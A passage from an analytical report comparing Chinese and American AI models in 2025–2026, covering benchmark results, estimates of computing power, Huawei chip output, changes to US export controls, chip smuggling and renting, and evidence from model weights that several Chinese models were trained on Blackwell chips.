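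The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls. But CAISI had committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

Artificial Analysis, which has no such connection to the government, found a smaller gap. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored V4 Pro at 52 on its index and GPT-5.5 at 60. Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 54. Using the same index, yaroslavvb calculated that V4 Pro was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which put it only 2.2 months behind. Estimates of V4 Pro's lag therefore range from about two months to eight.

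V4 did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest American model of similar ability, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. This was an improvement on CAISI's earlier evaluation, in which DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both cost and performance.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. Of the 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose which results to publish, but outside tests were also favourable. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi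 K3* (2026) gave it 57 on the index, three points below Fable 5.

K3 also did well on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps secret. The tasks resemble office work and require a model to produce items such as spreadsheets from thousands of files. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574. It was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. The result is evidence against the idea that Chinese models do well only on questions their developers could have seen.

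But when the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability, they placed it significantly below the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one benchmark, ExploitBench, the model has to turn 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome lets the attacker run any code on the target computer. The strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

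The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for attackers, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-protected company.

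UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public versions refuse many hacking requests, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap in what an ordinary criminal can use is therefore smaller than the gap in ability.

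By mid-2026, the leading Chinese models no longer had a price advantage as large as R1's over o1. K3 cost $0.94 per task on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and scored slightly higher. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, nearly seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1. V4 Pro cost only $0.04 per task but was much weaker. American companies were also competing on cheaper models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed new models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI that cost no more per task than GLM-5.2, which cost $0.32.

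### A harder index

The measured gap widened when Artificial Analysis changed its index on 28 October 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that, for the first time, 60% of the score depended on private questions or hidden answers. The best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader on the old version. On the new version, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

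IT之家 concluded that the change had removed score inflation caused by developers optimising for public questions. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, which may suit American models better. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once, so the totals don't separate their effects.

Even on the harder index, Chinese models did not trail on every test. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and K3.1 Pro 37%. But K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, with 67%. In FrontierCode 2.0, where the maintainers of real software projects decide whether they would accept a model's changes, V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

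Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. K3 scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* gives it 44 on a later version, although the model had not become worse.

*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by November the leading American score was 65 and the leading Chinese score was 47. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* confirms that the American score belonged to Claude Fable 5.2. If both scores come from the new version, the gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in about a month, nearly all of it because American models had improved. Another Chinese release could reverse part of that increase just as quickly.

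### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can use, so they miss whatever American companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1 on the ECI, a level o3 was the first to pass. K2 Thinking came nearly seven months after o3's release and more than ten months after its announcement. The longer lag assumes that the announced version of o3 was as good as the released one.

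Chinese companies also test their models before release, so the published lag is wrong only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. Nobody outside the companies knows how long those delays are, but if American companies held their models back for four months and Chinese companies for two, the published lag would be two months too short.

Some American models are never sold to the general public. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after it had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. A comparison that omits such models understates America's lead in hacking.

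### Whether the gap has narrowed

The measurements since R1 do not all move in the same direction.

| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lag on the ECI | 7 months on average, 2023 to 2025 | 6 to 7 months, November 2026 | Held |
| CAISI, lag across five subjects | Shorter, by its trend lines | About 8 months, April 2026 | Widened |
| UK AISI, lag in hacking | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, July 2026 | Narrowed |
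| Bloomberg Intelligence, score gap | 10% to 15%, average of the previous year | 6%, June 2026 | Narrowed |
| Arena, rating gap | None, February 2025 | 39 points, March 2026 | Widened slightly |
| Artificial Analysis, old tests | 6 points, April 2026 | 3 points, July 2026 | Narrowed |
| Artificial Analysis, new tests | 12 points, October 2026 | 18 points, November 2026 | Widened |

The clearest evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from UK AISI, which found, according to NDTV, that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But that finding covers only hacking, and it compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The fall from 9% to 6% in Bloomberg's figures covers a single month.

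The evidence that the gap is widening also has weaknesses. The Decoder pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant gap at about the same time. The gap's jump in October came from new tests, and its increase in November came mostly from better American models.

Epoch's figures are the best guide to the trend because they use one method for the whole period. They suggest that the lag has stayed at about half a year. Ahmed cites Epoch for the latest estimate, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, though he gives a figure of up to nine months in his headline. The true figure may be slightly lower, because K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index and may be closer to the American models on the ECI too. The lag is now a little longer than R1's four months behind o1-preview,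 but about the same as the average since 2023.

In December 2026, Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, observed in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the previous year, yet people kept describing China as closing the gap. Qian thought the main cause was anxiety about losing a race, which led people to seize on selective evidence.

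The timing of releases probably contributes. A Chinese model gets the most attention on the day it comes out, when it is also closest to the leading American model. In July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on the ECI, 2 points below xAI's Grok 4, the best American model that month. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's main releases that November and December scored no higher than Qwen3. By then Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, and the gap had grown to almost 9 points.

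## Whether the chip shortage held Chinese developers back

By late 2026 Chinese models were about half a year behind American ones, roughly the same lag as before R1. Supporters of chip controls can say that Chinese companies would have caught up by then with enough chips, and critics can reply that the companies kept pace despite the shortage. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how large the shortage was, which delays it caused and how far Chinese chips could make up for it.

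### How much computing power each country has

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes research on global problems, put the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 times in late 2026. Figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, imply an advantage of about seven times. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

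The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI assigns a chip to the country where it ends up, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and American companies own data centres worldwide. Other estimates cover only the chips made in one year. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, collected two of the older figures in the table.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
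|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Tao in 2025 | Shares of world AI computing power | About 5 times |
| RAND, cited by Tao in 2025 | High-performance clusters | Up to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where chips have ended up since 2022 | About 7 times |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Total AI computing power | About 16 times |
| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
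| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Yearly production | About 50 times |

Analysts usually convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, Chinese production and access to Western cloud services, and got 2.7 million for all of China. A colleague worked backwards from the work Chinese AI companies do and got 2.8 million, but admitted to a lot of guessing. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has around 5 million.

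National totals also overstate what a single Chinese developer can use, because China divides a smaller total among more developers. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that three companies dominate the American frontier, while dozens build competitive models in China. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

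A disadvantage of this size should show up as a delay. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that, on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind. If a 16-fold disadvantage costs 13 months, the effective computing power behind the best models must be growing about 13-fold a year, counting better methods as extra computing power:

16^(12 ÷ 13) ≈ 12.9

At the same rate of growth, a sevenfold disadvantage would put Chinese developers about nine months behind, and a fourfold one about six and a half, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI measures. If the true ratio is 16, they have made up for a factor of four by other means, such as better engineering or distillation, but if it is seven, they have made up for a factor of less than two. The calculation is rough, but it shows that how much these other means must explain depends heavily on which estimate of China's computing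 power is right.

### Why V4 took sixteen months

DeepSeek seemed to be the clearest case of a company slowed by the chip shortage. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, but its next full generation, V4, did not come out until April 2026.

People had expected DeepSeek to release R2, the successor to R1, in May 2025. That August, eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* summarised a Financial Times report on the delay. Chinese officials had urged DeepSeek to train R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei's line of AI processors. Huawei sent engineers to work in DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run on the Ascend chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the model.

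ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translated a later account by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose sources described a serious training failure in mid-2025, probably the same episode. DeepSeek was adapting its training software to Ascend at the time, and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. Liang also made demands that were hard to reconcile with the work. DeepSeek postponed training a model that could generate images as well as text, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. In April 2026 it began looking for outside investors, partly to pay for larger models and partly to keep its researchers after several had left for Tencent, ByteDance and other companies.

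The failed run shows that Ascend chips were hard to train on in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the shortage, because DeepSeek tried them at the urging of officials. ChinaTalk thought DeepSeek had carried more of the burden of proving Chinese chips worked than any other developer, while its competitors used smuggled chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. It thought this had probably delayed V4 by months. The controls contributed indirectly to the delay by giving Beijing a reason to want a Chinese alternative. But a company with the same number of Nvidia chips and no political pressure might have finished much sooner.

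V4's size points the same way. Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek’s sequel failed to impress* took the 16-month interval as a hint that V4 had needed a great deal of processing power. DeepSeek did not publish a training cost, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives enough information for an estimate. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb multiplies the parameters in use by the number of tokens and then by six:

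V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 calculations

V4 Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 calculations

V4 Pro therefore needed only about three times as much pretraining as V3. At V3's efficiency, that would take 7.9 million H800 hours, or a little over five months on the 2,048 chips that trained V3, and DeepSeek reportedly owned many more. But *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model, once experiments and later training are included. At one fifth, V4 Pro would have taken about 39 million chip-hours, enough to occupy 10,000 H800s for over five months. That is a heavy load for a company that also has to serve its users, but it wouldn't take 16 months, so the failed run and the disputes inside the company probably explain much of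 the delay.

### What DeepSeek said about its limits

DeepSeek's own papers offer better evidence that the shortage affected its models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than Google's Gemini 3 Pro "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer calculations during training. DeepSeek planned to close that gap by using more computing power for pretraining. However, the paper claimed that the model matched GPT-5 on reasoning tests.

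This fits the pattern from R1, which had trailed o1 most on factual recall. A model picks up most of its facts during pretraining, so a developer with few chips can compete in mathematics more easily than in general knowledge. As planned, DeepSeek then trained V4 Pro on more than twice as many tokens as V3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model substantially narrowed, but did not close, the knowledge gap with Google's best model.

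DeepSeek also kept making its models more efficient. On a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did and 10% of the attention cache. DeepSeek evidently pursued both efficiency and scale, since it used these gains to run a bigger model on longer texts, as Amodei had said companies would.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

In November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported delays described by people familiar with two other Chinese developers. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies getting better at stopping others from distilling their models. A shortage of chips mainly threatened the rest of the schedule. The source thought GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 because of a US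 rule that took effect on 19 November and restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres.

Moonshot expected to suffer more, because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. It had released a major model every six months, with Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expected that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it lost all access to computing power abroad and data centres in China could not make up the difference. The forecast comes from anonymous sources, and a company in Moonshot's position might exaggerate the damage to win sympathy or understate it to reassure investors. But it is one of the few estimates of how much a real shortage would slow a leading developer.

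Other people in the industry had been pessimistic for some time. TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two* quotes Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, who told a conference in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening. The head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI at "20% or less".

Chinese developers were short of money as well as chips. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but by 2026 the company was postponing projects partly because it didn't have enough. Even without export controls, companies with so little revenue would have bought fewer chips than their American competitors, so the controls can't account for the whole difference in computing power.

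### How many chips Huawei can make

The critics of export controls expected China to replace the missing American chips with its own. Huawei is the main candidate, and Epoch AI published a detailed comparison with Nvidia in its report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*. It estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the difference in computing power is larger:

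Huawei: 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 23 million H100-equivalents

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. One reason is that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and fits half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does for Nvidia.

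Memory limits Huawei even more than chip quality does, because of the December 2024 US restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million units of this memory from Samsung in the month before the restrictions took effect. Huawei has been drawing on such stockpiles since, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's 2026 production breaks down as follows.

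| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

80,000 Hours wrote that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. That figure matches the 240,000 chips in the third row, but it covers only high-bandwidth memory. If the slower memory in the 950PR is also Chinese, the share rises to about two-thirds. Huawei could then make many chips without foreign memory, but those chips are better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer, which depends on fast memory.

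The outlook for the next few years is poor. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects that its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, and Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should fall from 73 times to 11. But over the same period its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine:

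2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output

Epoch AI found that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

These are forecasts, and they cover only Huawei. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and several Chinese internet companies design their own. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, but even on memory speed, its 2026 output using Chinese-made memory comes to only 1.4% of Nvidia's. Huawei does not appear to be catching up with Nvidia, based on Epoch AI's numbers, though Jensen Huang may be right that the controls gave China's chip industry the spirit to speed up.

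### Training on Chinese chips

A developer needs only a small part of a country's chips to train one model. For example, the food-delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether the claim was plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.0 × 10^25 calculations. He thought that an older Ascend model best fitted Meituan's description of its chips, and that 50,000 of those chips could have finished the run in about 33 days. Nobody outside Meituan can confirm how smoothly the run went.

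LongCat took about as much computation as V4 Pro, so a Chinese company had apparently completed a training run of that size on Chinese chips a year after DeepSeek's failure. The model was competent, but only about as good as smaller American ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A stronger model would need more. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pretrain a model like Kimi K3, or 33 to 146 days depending on how often the chips broke down or sat idle. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically do it in five days. He concluded that a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year. On Epoch AI's figures, that is 16% to 31% of the 950DTs Huawei would make in 2026.

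Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more in training models than in running them. In the leaked investor meeting of July 2026, Liang reportedly treated 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Cunningham found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimated that in training an Nvidia GB300 did eight to ten times as much work as a Huawei chip. Training depends on arithmetic speed, where Huawei is further behind than in memory speed, and it also needs thousands of chips to exchange results without a fault.

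Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) describes a report by The Information that DeepSeek would try again, pretraining its next model on 950DTs from as early as the end of 2026. DeepSeek reportedly considered this its biggest gamble. It also planned to buy at least 160,000 of the chips, though according to an earlier report, they were mainly for running models rather than training them.

Huxiu expected the main difficulty to come from connecting so many chips. In DeepSeek's tests, the speed at which each chip collected results from the experts fell by about 20% when the work was spread over 128 chips instead of eight. Breakdowns also become more frequent as a cluster grows. Huawei claims that a group of 1,000 chips runs for 300 hours on average before something fails, so a cluster of 16,000 would fail about every 19 hours:

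300 × 1,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 19 hours

Nvidia clusters break down too, but their users have had years to develop software that recovers quickly. Huxiu expected no results before 2027 and thought the full effect would not be visible until 2028.

### Strong models under the same shortage

Other evidence suggests the shortage did less damage than these figures imply. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on some tests in the summer of 2026, after almost four years of controls. Cunningham estimated that K3's pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^25 calculations, though he had to guess how much text Moonshot had used. That is only two and a half times V4 Pro's total, so much of K3's quality must have come from its design and later training. K3 is weaker evidence of what Chinese developers could do without American chips, because Moonshot rents them abroad.

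*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) made a similar argument about V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100 and was no better. The paper concluded that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely stop progress in the countries they target, but hardly any supporter of controls claimed that they could. Llama was also one of the least efficient large American models of the time, so the comparison exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency advantage over its American competitors in general.

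Scarcity kept pushing Chinese companies towards efficiency. When Zhipu could not release GLM-5.5 on time, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let the model match others with 2 or 3 trillion. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed China's emphasis on efficient models and practical uses partly to its limited access to computing power and capital, and partly to the government's priorities.

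The controls also brought customers to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, as Chinese companies looked for alternatives to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults in the software and help to fix them, which makes the chips more attractive to the next developer. DeepSeek has adapted several of its main programming tools for Ascend and published them. Epoch AI considers the cycle real but still at an early stage, since Chinese developers choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

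Some of that demand would have existed without American controls. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) noted that Beijing had been pressing companies to buy Chinese, and that in August 2025 it warned them against Nvidia's H20, which was legal to buy. The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules whatever the United States did. It also argued that Huawei could not make enough chips for the Chinese market, so American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei's.

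### What would settle the question

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if the United States had never restricted chips. Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia, but limited revenue would have held them back. Huawei would have had fewer customers, though Beijing would still have supported it. DeepSeek might have released V4 in 2025, or it might have copied its competitors and never developed some of its efficiency techniques.

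This uncertainty lets each side explain away almost any result. Anthropic, an interested party, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's strong models to talent, loopholes and distillation. On that view, a wide gap between American and Chinese models shows that the controls work, and a narrow one shows that China is evading them. Opponents of the controls can likewise treat every strong Chinese model as proof that the controls failed and every weak one as a sign that Chinese chips need more time.

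Supporters of the export controls would find it harder to dismiss a model that matched the American frontier and was trained wholly on Chinese chips. LongCat was trained wholly on Chinese chips but does not match the frontier. K3 comes closer to matching it but also relied on foreign chips. If DeepSeek's next model met both conditions, the controls could no longer keep frontier training out of China, though they could still limit how many such models China trained and how many people used them. Such a model would not prove that the controls had sped up China's progress, since Huawei might have reached the same point with government support alone.

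Moonshot may provide an earlier test. Its usual schedule would put Kimi K4 in January 2027, but one source told The Business Times that the loss of foreign computing power could delay it until mid-2027. If K4 arrives on time without that computing power, that would suggest Moonshot needed it less than it thought. A delay would support the hawks, but less clearly, because American companies are also making their models harder to distill, which could also delay K4.

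## How much Chinese models relied on American chips and models

Between R1's release and late 2026, the US government loosened its chip controls about as often as it tightened them. Chinese developers bought, smuggled and rented American chips throughout, and several appear to have trained their models on answers from American models. Because Chinese companies never faced a strict ban, the half-year lag of late 2026 can't show what they would have managed under one.

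### Changes to the chip rules

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Amodei, RAND and others had asked for such a restriction after R1. In May the administration dropped the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. In July it said it would grant the H20 licences after all.

In January 2026 the United States approved sales of the H200, which computes nearly seven times as fast as the H20. It matches the H100's computing speed and has faster memory. By November 2026 Nvidia could legally sell both the H20 and the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. Beijing, however, told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the H200 to protect China's own chipmakers, as 80,000 Hours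 reports. It had warned them against the H20 the previous summer.

The later changes tightened the controls. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that Commerce Department guidance of 31 May 2026 applied the licensing rules to companies outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. A Chinese company could not avoid the rules by having a foreign subsidiary take delivery. The rule on the use of American chips in foreign data centres followed on 19 November.

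The halt in H20 sales that some people wanted lasted three months, which is too short to affect a model that takes a year or more to develop. The rental rule came too late to affect any model released by November 2026.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy legal American chips, smuggle banned ones and rent others in other countries.

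In the largest legal purchases of 2026 that 80,000 Hours describes, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards. People normally use this kind of card for gaming and design, and it falls just under the limits in the export rules. The cards have slower memory than data-centre chips and lack NVLink, so they are better for running models than for training large ones, but a million of them still provide a lot of computing power.

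The best figure for smuggling comes from Epoch AI, which found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. $3 billion would buy 150,000 Hopper chips at the $20,000 each that Amodei had used, or about 43,000 Blackwell chips at about $70,000 each installed. Individual criminal cases are much smaller. In one, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips.

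Enforcement seems to have reduced this trade somewhat. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export the chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries, so total trade probably fell by less.

Renting was the main way Chinese companies got access to American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. The export rules covered shipping chips but did not stop Chinese companies from using chips that stayed abroad. Tencent made a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, were going into a Malaysian site for ByteDance. ByteDance could thus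 legally use nearly as many Blackwells as a smuggler could buy for $3 billion.

Distance did little to stop Chinese engineers from using chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. If each server held eight chips, as DeepSeek's did, they had about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

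Chips that TSMC had earlier made for Huawei in violation of the controls may have mattered more than smuggling. They gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Some sanctioned Chinese chipmakers also built physical bridges to neighbouring facilities that were not on the American list and could still import advanced machines.

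### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

For most of this period, claims that Chinese training runs used banned chips came from anonymous sources. The first came in December 2025, when The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. In February, Reuters cited a senior American official who believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. But in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using more of them in Thailand.

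On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It presented the first technical evidence of this, which he had found in the models' weights.

Before training starts, software fills a model's parameters with random-looking numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, divides this work among thousands of threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

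Hopper chips such as the H100 and H800 have 132 processing units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each unit runs up to 2,048 threads, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, so the spacing between one thread's numbers differs by chip:

Hopper: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 positions

B200 or B300: 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 positions

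GB200 or GB300: 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 positions

Training changes nearly all of these starting values but leaves a few alone. For example, a model has a row of numbers for every token it can read, and a token's row may stay unchanged if the token never appears in the training text. DePue looked for these unchanged values, searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that would produce them, and then tested the best combination on weights he had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, he expected the best chance match to reach about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For each of the six models whose results pointed to Blackwell, the strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

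For V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, he also ran PyTorch on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows exactly. The Russian-language *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that another 16 rows were very similar and that training had partly changed the last eight. An H100 reproduced none of the 469 rows. For V3, which DeepSeek had trained on H800s, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3.

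DePue checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. One was Nemotron-3 Ultra, for which Nvidia had disclosed using the GB200. The table shows his results for the six Chinese models and his estimates of how many chips each training run needed.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number | Range |
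|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |
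| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November | GB200 or GB300 | No separate estimate | |

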